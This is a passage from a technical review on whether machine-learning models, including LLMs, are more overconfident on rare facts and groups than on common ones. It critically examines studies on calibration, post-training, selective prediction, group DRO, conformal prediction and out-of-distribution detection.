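In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) also measured confidence. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to name the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. They measured confidence by averaging the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in its answer. They measured popularity by counting the language editions of Wikipedia that cover a person, place or work, and association by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer.

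Two of the models show the general pattern (the gaps are in percentage points):

| Questions | ChatGPT: accuracy, confidence | Gap | Llama-3-8B: accuracy, confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 94%, 99% | 4 | 72%, 90% | 19 |
| Songs | 72%, 95% | 23 | 36%, 79% | 43 |
| Basketball players | 35%, 79% | 44 | 13%, 60% | 47 |

The difference between the films and the lesser-known songs and players is hard to attribute to rarity, though it seems to support the gap claim. The three sets also ask for different kinds of fact, and low accuracy leaves more room for a gap. ChatGPT's gap is 76% of the largest possible for films, 81% for songs and 68% for players.

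Ni and colleagues then examined only the wrong answers to see what was correlated with high confidence. They used partial rank correlations, which compare how two quantities rank the answers after removing the influence of other measured quantities. The correlation between confidence and association was between 0.18 and 0.50 for films, depending on the model, and between 0.14 and 0.66 for songs. The models therefore tended to be more confident in a wrong answer if Wikipedia often mentions it alongside the subject of the question, such as a film's producer in place of its director. Right answers usually have even stronger associations, so the models may be relying on a cue that works most of the time.

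The evidence that models fall back on famous answers is less consistent. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about films, the median director had pages in 5 language editions, while the median correct director had pages in 21, so ChatGPT often named someone more obscure than the right person. For basketball players, the wrong cities were more famous, as expected, with a median of 186 editions compared with 75 for the right ones. ChatGPT also named the same cities repeatedly. The number of distinct cities was only 13% of the number of wrong answers, compared with 79% for directors.

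Birthplaces are thus the clearest case of models falling back on frequent answers, but there the correlation between confidence and association was only between −0.10 and 0.04 for the three models tested. ChatGPT was slightly less confident in answers that named more popular cities. Ni and colleagues suggest that there was too little variation to detect a link, since nearly all the wrong answers were well-known cities and few articles mention a player together with a city. That is plausible, but it leaves the films and songs as the main evidence for a link with confidence. The study is also correlational, and counts from Wikipedia only approximate what the models saw in training.

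Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the popularity measures. On questions the network had not been trained on, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 76.5% to 25.4%. A standard correction that uses only confidence, replacing each level with the accuracy observed at that level, lowered the figure to 30.5%, so 46 of the 51 points could be gained without the popularity measures. Popularity mainly helped rank right answers above wrong ones. Adding the association measure to a network that used only confidence raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. The models' confidence therefore left out some information about how well known an answer was, but much of their overconfidence was general rather than specific to little-known answers.

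### Multiple-choice questions with famous wrong options

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, varied the popularity of the wrong answers. They took 12,210 questions, had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each, and measured every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They wrote several four-option versions of each question, with the same right answer but different wrong ones. In one version all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer, and in another all three were less popular.

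Across 22 open models, average confidence in the chosen option stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular that option was, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular options to 0.03 for the most popular. This looks like the overconfidence that the fallback explanation predicts.

Most of the fall in accuracy comes from how the questions were built. The study's detailed breakdown covers the version in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so a very popular choice is almost certain to be wrong, whoever makes it. Only about 4% of the right answers in this version have a popularity score above 0.7, the cut-off for the top group. If two of the three wrong options usually score above 0.7, someone choosing at random would be right on about 2% of their choices in the top group. Accuracy also did not decline steadily as popularity rose. It was 46% for unpopular choices,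 57% for those of medium popularity and 4% for the most popular, and confidence in the middle group almost exactly matched accuracy.

The same problem affects another result in the study. Abdallah and colleagues added the popular wrong options to questions that five models had answered correctly without seeing any options. When the models erred, they chose an option more popular than the correct answer 99.8% of the time, but all the wrong options were more popular than it was.

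Comparing whole versions of the test avoids this problem. Averaged over the 22 models and four sets of questions, accuracy was 43.8% when the wrong options were more popular than the correct answer and 43.3% when they were less popular. If popularity alone led models to wrong answers, the first figure should be clearly lower. Abdallah and colleagues point out that popular options can be easier to rule out, which could hide a tendency to choose them.

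Stronger models did score lower when the wrong options were popular. On one set of 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 59% right with popular wrong options and 67% with unpopular ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55% and 65%. Popular options can therefore mislead even capable models, but the study gives no confidence figures for these two, so the result doesn't show whether they were overconfident.

### Rare programming languages

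Programming languages offer another way to compare common and rare subjects, because public rankings show how widely people use each one. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and several smaller open models, on multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding, which psychologists still dispute, that the least competent people overestimate themselves most.

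The study measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, models gave a number between 0 and 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, they chose which of two questions they were surer of, and the study combined many such choices into ratings, as chess does with game results. Models were more overconfident in programming languages where they did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and close to calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. That would support the gap claim, although low accuracy again leaves more room for overconfidence.

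The correlations in the study's tables do not support this headline. If it were right, confidence minus accuracy would correlate negatively with accuracy across languages. The tables instead use absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which can be large even in a language where the model is perfectly calibrated. This measure's correlation with accuracy is positive, at 0.775. Taken literally, that means "overestimation" was greater in languages where models were more accurate, and the study draws that conclusion in one passage.

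The tables also give identical correlations and p-values for the comparisons across 37 languages and across six models. The p-value of about 0.00000002 fits 37 data points, but a correlation of 0.775 across only six would have a p-value of about 0.07, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The plots may still be right, but these correlations cannot count as support for them.

One part of the study nearly tests the rise claim, about the effects of practice on common cases. The researchers trained models further on either one programming language or eight, and again correlated "overestimation" with accuracy. The correlation was 0.775 with no extra training, 0.831 after training on eight languages, and 0.921 after training on one. They conclude that specialisation strengthens the effect.

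This does not show that specialisation widens the gap, because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how large either one is. If specialisation halved every language's gap, the correlation could stay the same or rise. The figure for models with no extra training is also identical to the one from the 37-language test, although this comparison used eight languages and a different set of tasks. The basic design is still good. Researchers could train a model on Python alone and report its confidence and accuracy on Prolog before and after, which would show whether practice in the common language had widened the gap in the rare one.

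### Newer models and signs of lower confidence

*I-CALM* (2026) told two newer models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini, how it would score right answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer. Under every scoring scheme, both models had higher calibration error on rare facts than on common ones. This measure counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it does not show how much of the difference was overconfidence. Under one scheme, about 65% of the answers each model gave about rare facts were wrong.

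*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, testing whether products recommended by Claude and Mistral models existed in the shop's catalogue. The study grouped users by the popularity of a target product held back for the test. On Amazon data, the share of recommended products that existed fell from 52% to 28% for Mistral, and from 50% to 40% for Claude, between users with the most popular targets and those with the least popular. Average confidence hardly changed, so overconfidence grew by about 24 points for Mistral and 10 for Claude. The difference on Yelp data was smaller but in the same direction.

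*Beyond Questions* (2026) scored the accuracy and coverage of models' statements about 600 people, places and things. GPT-5.4's output contained fewer statements about obscure subjects, but they were almost as reliable as those about well-known ones. Its statements were correct 76% of the time for the most obscure third of subjects, 75% for the middle third and 79% for the best known. They covered 24%, 29% and 39% of the known facts, respectively. DeepSeek V3.2 was less accurate, particularly on obscure subjects, where 51% of its statements were correct, compared with 63% for the best known.

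As in *MoBayes*, GPT-5.4 was more cautious about rare subjects, but there are again no confidence figures to test directly whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is larger for those subjects. If GPT-5.4 had been equally sure of all its statements, the gap would have been only about 3 points larger for the most obscure subjects than for the best known.

GPT-4o mini was better at choosing which answers to withhold for rare facts than for common ones, even though its confidence was less well calibrated on rare facts. *I-CALM* scored how effectively a model withheld wrong answers while keeping right ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. GPT-4o mini got 0.57 on rare facts and 0.39 on common ones.

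Two other studies measured the probabilities that models give to text, not overconfidence, so they aren't the counter-evidence they appear to be. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (Parashar, Chagi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Across about 500 million hidden tokens, the models gave rare tokens lower probabilities than common ones, especially when most of the surrounding text was hidden too. *TailNLG* (2026) likewise found that language models gave lower probabilities to text about obscure subjects than to text about well-known ones.

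Both studies measured the probability of the true text, whereas overconfidence depends on the probability of the model's own answer. Suppose the right answer is an obscure director. One model gives that director 2% and spreads the rest over hundreds of names, while another also gives the director 2% but gives a famous colleague 95%. Both models get the same score on this measure, though the second is extremely overconfident. Low probabilities for rare words therefore show that models predict rare facts poorly, which is compatible with the gap claim.

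None of these studies reports confidence and accuracy separately for rare and common facts in the frontier models of late 2026. GPT-5.4's results suggest the gap may be smaller in stronger models, but how readily one model makes statements is weak evidence for a trend.

### How post-training changes confidence

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. According to Badhe and colleagues, this post-training can teach a model to hedge or refuse when a question is about an obscure fact, but it can also make the model's confidence on such questions less reliable.

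*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models before and after post-training on 22,267 factual questions. It counted "confident errors", meaning wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. The original models each made between 38 and 104 of these, and the post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

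Part of this increase arises because post-trained models are highly confident far more often, whether they are right or wrong. A fairer test is the error rate among answers given with at least 95% confidence. Calculated from the published counts, this rate was 3% to 4% for the original models, about what such confidence implies, and 11% to 26% for the post-trained versions. Post-training therefore made the models overconfident even in the answers they were surest of. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, partly because the two versions answered in different formats.

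Huang and colleagues tested the effect of formatting by giving three post-trained models the same prompts as the original models, without the usual chat formatting. The post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals. For Llama-3-8B, confident errors rose from 18 to 637 with chat formatting but only to 108 without it, so changes to the model's weights alone account for about 15% of the added errors. The corresponding figures are 34% for Qwen3-8B and 51% for Mistral-7B. The rest of the added errors appeared only with chat formatting, which is how people normally use these models. These counts don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that weight changes explain most of the increase.

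Confident errors were most common for moderately to very obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. In more than a third of the confident errors examined in Mistral-7B, the first token of the right answer was not among the model's 50 most likely tokens. In those cases the right answer was not a close second, which fits the idea that the model was filling in for a missing fact.

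The training method helps explain the change. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from pairs of answers, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. As with the standard loss in the previous section, the loss never reaches zero, however far apart the probabilities are, so training keeps pushing them apart. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same pairs eight times, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 48% to 44%. When they limited how far apart the probabilities could move, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and its accuracy held steady.

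In this experiment, repeated training on preferences raised confidence without improving accuracy on common facts, which supports a rival to the rise claim. The experiment also gives little support to the peak claim. Confident errors fell to 2,137 after ten passes, but overall calibration error kept growing.

Post-training can also make errors harder to detect. Huang and colleagues asked models the same question ten times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. Before post-training, this variation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. Afterward the AUROC fell to 0.51, barely better than guessing, because the models often repeated the same invented answer. Other signals may remain more reliable. In the six models tested in *Popular but Wrong*, all post-trained, token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84.

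### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is now a standard part of post-training. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a confident mistake earns the same reward as a hesitant one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 88% to over 98%, including on problems it got wrong.

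Developers can add a reward for calibration. One version, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested on the same model, is

$$R = z-(c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the confidence the model states. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$, which is smallest when $c=p$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Training with this reward did lower calibration error, but AUROC failed to rise, so the model got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

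Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's habits before reinforcement learning. The three models they examined nearly always stated one of a few high numbers, and gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can adjust only what a model actually tries. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns an average reward of $u_i$ compared with $J$ overall, the push on that value is

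$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

Training only weakly reinforces a confidence value that the model states once in 1,000 responses, even when that value would earn the best reward. The easiest improvement is for the model to shift between the few values it already uses until its average confidence is about right.

A made-up example shows how this can weaken the separation between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 900 questions about common facts and gets 75% right, and 100 about rare facts and gets 25% right. It states 95% confidence on the common facts and 85% on the rare ones, so overall it is 24 points overconfident, with an AUROC of 0.61. Training then leads it to state 70%, its overall accuracy, for every answer. Calibration error drops to zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because all answers now have the same confidence. The model's overconfidence on rare facts shrinks from 60 points to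 45, but its stated confidence no longer indicates which answers concern rare facts.

The model that Wang and colleagues trained showed a milder form of this problem. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. The two sets differed in difficulty rather than rarity, though a model whose confidence falls so little on harder problems will probably also be overconfident on rare facts it finds hard.

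The researchers largely prevented this by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning. They used examples spread evenly across confidence levels, with low confidence attached to the model's wrong answers, so that it would output a wider range of confidence values. With this preparation, all five reinforcement learning methods they tested produced better calibration and separation of right from wrong answers, at similar accuracy.

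## Classifiers that may decline to answer

In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. A hospital might accept a classifier's X-ray readings when its confidence is at least 90% and send the other X-rays to a radiologist. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, points out that an expert can still use the model's withheld answer as a tentative candidate. Selective prediction works only if the model is less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. A model that makes confident errors on rare cases will answer those cases when it should decline.

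### Thresholds, coverage and error

With $c_i$ for the confidence on case $i$ and $y_i=1$ for a right answer, as before, a threshold $\tau$ gives

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i:c_i\ge\tau\}}{n},\qquad \text{selective error}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i:c_i\ge\tau,\;y_i=0\}}{\#\{i:c_i\ge\tau\}}.$$

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective error is the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective error against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Raising the threshold lowers selective error only if the answers it removes are wrong more often than the answers that remain.

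A model that is right on 87.5% of cases would ideally answer only those cases and decline the rest, making no errors at 87.5% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves that a model's shortfall from this ideal is at most the sum of three terms: noise in the cases themselves, error in the model's estimates, and mistakes in ranking answers by confidence. But the bound applies to all cases together, so a model can do badly on a rare group without affecting it much.

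For example, suppose a classifier faces 950 common cases and 50 rare ones:

| Threshold | Coverage | Common cases: right / answered | Rare cases: right / answered | Accuracy on all answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 855 / 950 (90%) | 20 / 50 (40%) | 87.5% |
| 70% | 84% | 760 / 800 (95%) | 12 / 40 (30%) | 91.9% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 594 / 600 (99%) | 5 / 25 (20%) | 95.8% |

Overall accuracy rises by 8 points while accuracy on rare cases halves. This could happen if the classifier has low confidence but is often right when it detects the unusual detail in a rare case, and is confident but wrong when it misses the detail. The threshold would then remove mostly correct answers on rare cases. At the 90% threshold, confidence on the remaining rare cases is at least 90% and accuracy is 20%, so the overconfidence gap is at least 70 points.

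Published curves rarely allow that last calculation, because they usually show coverage but not the threshold. Like AUROC, these curves depend only on the order of the confidences, so they cannot measure the gap.

### The finding of 2020

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. They used five datasets in which some feature usually accompanies a particular answer, and grouped the cases by both the feature and the right answer. They then trained standard networks and raised the confidence threshold for answering.

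| Dataset | Question | Usual worst group | Share of training data | Accuracy on the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | Blond men | 0.9% | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Waterbirds shown over land | 1.2% | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Patients with fluid but no support device | 4.9% | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | Mixed |
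| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | "Neither" pairs with a negation word | Not given | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. The worst group's error rate therefore went from one and a half times the other's to five times. Such gaps matter in the X-ray dataset. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and then miss the fluid in patients who have not yet been treated.

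Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spread them evenly across groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group, so they were declining to answer too few of the cases they would have got wrong in that group.

Their explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence of a right answer, or minus the confidence of a wrong one. For a choice between two answers, they measure confidence as $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability given to the chosen answer. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If $F(m)$ is the share of margins at or below $m$, accuracy among answered cases is

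$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

Jones and colleagues proved that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy that starts at 50% or more, and never raises accuracy that starts below 50%, if the distribution of margins is symmetric around its mean and "left-log-concave". The second condition means that the logarithm of $F$ never curves upwards below the mean. Bell curves meet both conditions.

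Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 illustrate this. If a group's margins centre on 1, its accuracy rises from 84% with no confidence threshold to 96% at a threshold of 88% and 99% at a threshold of 98%. If they centre on −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18% and then 9% at the same thresholds, because most of the highly confident answers are wrong.

The theorem fits CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group started below 50%, but it does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device. In those two datasets, the worst group started above 50%, but a long tail of confident errors skewed its margins, and its accuracy first rose and then fell.

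### Whether a falling curve shows overconfidence

When a classifier chooses between two answers, its confidence in the chosen one is at least 50%, so any group with accuracy below 50% has a positive overconfidence gap. The CelebA result therefore fits the gap claim. However, Jones and colleagues defined their groups partly by the right answer, which can make even a perfectly calibrated classifier look overconfident, as with the forecaster who says "99% safe".

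Suppose 2% of men are blond, and hair lightness measured from a photograph follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2.5 for blond men and 0 for other men. A classifier that correctly combines this measurement with the 2% base rate is perfectly calibrated, and no classifier using the same measurement could make fewer errors overall. Yet it classifies only 38% of blond men correctly, and only 29% of the blond men it classifies with at least 90% confidence. As the theorem predicts, its accuracy on blond men falls when the confidence threshold rises.

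The falling curve on CelebA is therefore good evidence that a threshold can harm a rare group, but weaker evidence that the classifier's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. A fairer test would group cases by something known beforehand.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) tested a classifier that could decline to answer on 20,000 online comments, grouped by the first identity they mention. A small language model, DistilBERT, judged whether each comment was toxic. Letting it decline the 30% of comments it was least confident about cut its overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error rate for comments mentioning Muslims, women or men was then less than 4 percentage points above the rate for comments mentioning no identity. For comments mentioning white people, the difference was 20 points when the model had to answer every case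 and still 11 points when it could decline. The model gave a 91% probability of toxicity to the harmless sentence "His skin is white like the Clintons."

Calibration error was 1 point for comments mentioning no identity and between 4 and 14 points for the eight identity groups. Some of that difference is due to chance, because the measure counts random scatter as error and the identity groups had only 83 to 566 comments each, compared with 18,217 in the comparison group. Surana describes the errors as overconfidence, which would support the gap claim, but reports no signed gaps between confidence and accuracy. Comments about race or religion may also be harder to judge, so the groups may differ in difficulty as well as rarity.

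### Training for equal accuracy

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a training method that aims to help the worst group. Instead of the average loss over all cases, it minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\max_{g}\;\text{average loss on group } g.$$

It needs to know each case's group during training, but not when the model is in use.

Jones and colleagues applied thresholds to models trained this way. Accuracy on the worst group now rose as coverage fell, about as fast as if the answers had been spread evenly across groups, though it still fell slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The theorem suggests this was partly because accuracy was similar across groups before any threshold. Jones and colleagues found that the rest of the margin distribution had also become similar across groups, although group DRO does not directly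 control it.

The example of the blond men suggests that group DRO can make a classifier fairer to the rare group but worse calibrated on the population as a whole. Group DRO behaves roughly as if all groups were equally common. A classifier that treats blond men and other men as equally common classifies 89% of each group correctly. But of the men it gives a 90% probability of being blond, only about 16% are, because blond men are still 2% of the population.

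Surana's results show a similar drawback. Group DRO raised overall calibration error from 1 point to 13, and left no clear difference between the identity groups and other comments. Unlike in the 2020 study, declining to answer stopped helping, and the error rate rose as the model declined more cases. Surana attributes this to the poor calibration, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because poor calibration need not affect how the model ranks cases by confidence.

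The two studies may also have tested quite different methods under the same name. In Surana's training run, comments mentioning no identity kept 83% of the weight, so the rare groups had limited influence. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that how well group DRO works depends heavily on which subgroups the researchers choose.

Giving rare groups more weight can even create confident errors. Surana's standard model gave none of the harmless comments mentioning white people a toxicity probability above 99%. The share above 99% was 3.3% with group DRO and 3.8% when each group was weighted by its rarity.

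### Rare birds and rare diagnoses

The groups in those studies are rare combinations of common things. Other research concerns answers that are themselves rare.

*Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) tests four models that estimate the probability that each species is calling in a recording. It treats the 19 species that make up half of the test samples as common and pools the rest as rare. For the rare species, two models (AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE) gave probabilities that were too high on average, particularly at the low end of the scale. The other two, Perch v2 and a version of ConvNeXt, gave probabilities that were too low for both groups. At most two of the four models therefore support the gap claim.

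When the researchers examined one species at a time, calibration error tended to be lower for rarer species. The measure makes this likely, though they call it surprising. If a species calls in 10 of 10,000 clips, a model that always gives it a probability of 0% misses every call, yet its calibration error is only 0.1 points. For a species that calls in 1,000 clips, the same behaviour gives an error of 10 points. As this explanation predicts, the errors of Perch v2 and ConvNeXt rose linearly with the number of samples.

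The confidence in this study is also the probability that a bird is present, not the probability that the model's answer is right. A model that gives a rare bird a 0.1% chance of being present when it is there counts as underconfident, although it is almost certain of a wrong answer. A system that confidently overlooked a rare hazard would also count as underconfident. Schwinger and colleagues also defined rarity by the test recordings, so a "rare" species might have been common in training.

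In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026) assigned codes from the International Classification of Diseases to short diagnoses in Russian. Each code starts with a letter for a broad group of conditions. The classifier that predicted this letter was right 77.5% of the time, but it chose frequent letters too often and often gave them to diagnoses whose correct letter was rare.

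The full system used a large language model to help with about a third of cases, which a separate model selected as likely to benefit. This raised accuracy on three-character codes from 74.3% to 83.2%, but Kopanichuk and colleagues warn that rare classes remain unreliable.

*Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) proposes measuring this kind of error with the "False Head Rate", the share of cases from rare classes that a classifier assigns to frequent ones. The paper describes these errors as generally riskier than other mistakes. A classifier can make them without being overconfident, like the calibrated doctor who favours common diseases. Kopanichuk and colleagues found that confidence was imperfectly calibrated overall, but did not report it separately for rare letters, so their study doesn't test the gap claim.

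### Separate thresholds for rare groups

If one threshold fails a rare group, one remedy is to give that group its own. In *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) proved that the usual rules for declining can be far from optimal when every class counts equally, however rare it is. They derived a rule for this goal that gave better trade-offs on image classification.

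A separate threshold has limits, though. In the example of the 50 rare cases, any higher threshold makes accuracy on them worse, so the only safe choice is to decline them all. Surana tried a related remedy, setting a separate cut-off for each identity, the probability above which the system labels a comment toxic. The extra error rate fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments mentioning white people and rose from 9.3 to 11.2 for those mentioning Muslims. A cut-off can't separate harmless comments from toxic ones if both get the same extreme scores.

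Conformal prediction avoids some of this by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. In its simplest form, researchers score labelled examples that the model did not train on, each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. They set the threshold so that 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is within the threshold, and about 90% of such sets will contain the right answer. Researchers call this percentage "coverage", but "inclusion rate" avoids confusion with the share of cases answered. When there are only two possible answers, a set containing both amounts to declining to answer.

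The 90% is an average, so the rate for a small group can be far lower. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, used a standard classifier with one threshold and found an inclusion rate of 89% on all Waterbirds images but 51% on waterbirds over land. That group was 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold, so its 39-point shortfall lowered the average by only 1 point.

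Setting a threshold for each group raised the worst group's inclusion rate to 85% and nearly eliminated the differences in that rate between training methods, which included group DRO. The differences were as large as 36 points with a single threshold, but at most 2.4 points with separate ones. The drawback was larger sets, because the system listed both answers more often. For the worst group, the average set grew from 1.08 answers to 1.28, out of a possible two. The classifier's own probabilities did not change, so any overconfidence in them remained.

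Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires labelled examples from that group. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) explains that training uses up most examples of rare classes, leaving few or none for setting thresholds. In iNaturalist-2018, a large collection of wildlife photographs, the median class has two examples left. For a class with none, standard per-class methods cannot set a finite threshold, so they list every possible answer.

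The same three researchers propose a way around this in *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026). The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class, and classes with similar rows are easy to confuse. The method uses classes that have spare examples to learn how the arrangement of the rows relates to the best threshold. It then predicts an adjustment for classes without spare examples, but applies only a fraction of it because one bad prediction can ruin the result for a class.

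The method was tested on 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, after the examples that would have set those classes' thresholds were deleted. The lowest inclusion rate among the 300 rose by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) with no increase in average set size. Thresholds set with knowledge of the test answers would have raised it by 14 points. A simpler method that gave similar classes a shared threshold raised it by 5.4 points, too close to 5.8 to tell the two methods apart.

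These classes were not truly rare, since the classifier had trained on many images of each. When the researchers altered the weights to resemble those of truly rare classes, the gain became a loss of 1.4 points. The method made no difference on iNaturalist-2018, but most classes there have too few test images to measure one. The method guarantees the 90% rate only on average over the kinds of cases used to set the threshold, not for each rare class. It also does not help with inputs that belong to no known class.

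All this research tests finished models, so it bears on the gap claim but provides little evidence about the peak claim. Jones and colleagues, for example, trained their toxicity classifier for three passes through the data and kept only the version with the highest average accuracy. Their theorem suggests that during training, a higher threshold might harm a rare group at first and help it later, if the group's accuracy rises from below 50% to above it and its margins stay roughly bell-shaped. That would fit a gap that shrinks at the end of training, but only tests of earlier checkpoints could show whether the gap had first grown.

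## Detecting unfamiliar inputs at different stages of training

A few studies have tested earlier checkpoints on kinds of input that never appear in training. A classifier's answer to such an input is always wrong, so researchers add a detector that scores how familiar each input looks and flags those with low scores as out-of-distribution (OOD).

The overconfidence gap on these inputs equals the classifier's average confidence. If overconfidence peaks at the intermediate stage, as claimed, this confidence should be highest then and fall afterwards.

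### How a detector scores an input

The last layer of a classifier produces a number for each class, called a logit. With logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$, the classifier gives class $c$ the probability

$$p_c=\frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

The simplest detector uses the highest of these probabilities, known as the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its answer. The energy score uses the logits directly:

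$$E=-\log\sum_j e^{f_j}.$$

Lower energy means a more familiar input. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of 8, 2 and 2 for one image and 3, −3 and −3 for another. Its confidence is 99.5% for both images, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The energies are about −8 and −3, so a detector that uses energy can flag the second image without flagging the first, which is impossible using confidence alone.

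Other detectors use the network's features, which are the numbers it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score is based on the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much features normally vary. Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to the most similar training examples.

Researchers usually report two measures of how well a detector works. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar input gets a more familiar score than a random unfamiliar one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. A detector with an FPR95 of 43% can still have an AUROC above 0.9, because accepting 95% of familiar inputs means accepting some that look quite odd.

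Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they can stay the same while confidence on unfamiliar inputs rises. Detection results therefore test the peak claim only alongside evidence of how that confidence changed.

### Detection during a training run

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, trained the image network DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Throughout training, they used the energy score to measure FPR95 on three other image collections. Detection was best around epoch 60 and then got worse. Detection was also better at a middle stage of training with a different network, with the 100-class set CIFAR-100, and with four schedules for reducing the training step size.

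Ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline. An overfitting network gets worse on new images of familiar kinds, but here the loss on test images was still falling after epoch 60. Standard remedies for overfitting therefore helped little. In one comparison, choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy lowered FPR95 only from 38.3% to 37.8%.

Networks tend to learn typical images first. By epoch 60, the network had learned the typical images in each class but still misclassified atypical ones. Most of its mistakes were near the boundary between classes, and it was unsure about them. Over the remaining epochs, it learned the atypical images too. It became more confident about both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the energy scores of the two groups overlapped more.

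Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the network memorising atypical images. To fit a photograph of a cat that does not look much like other cats, a network may have to widen the range of features it associates with cats, and some unfamiliar images may then fall within that range.

To test this, they went back to the network at epoch 60 and sorted the training images by loss. In one experiment they picked 200 atypical images, which had high loss, and 200 typical images, which had low loss. The network classified 3.5% of the atypical images and all of the typical ones correctly. They then trained it further on one set or the other. FPR95 was 62.1% after the atypical images and 60.0% after the typical ones. Across 12 such comparisons, with two networks, two datasets and several set sizes, training on atypical images always gave the higher FPR95, by between 0.5 and 14.5 points.

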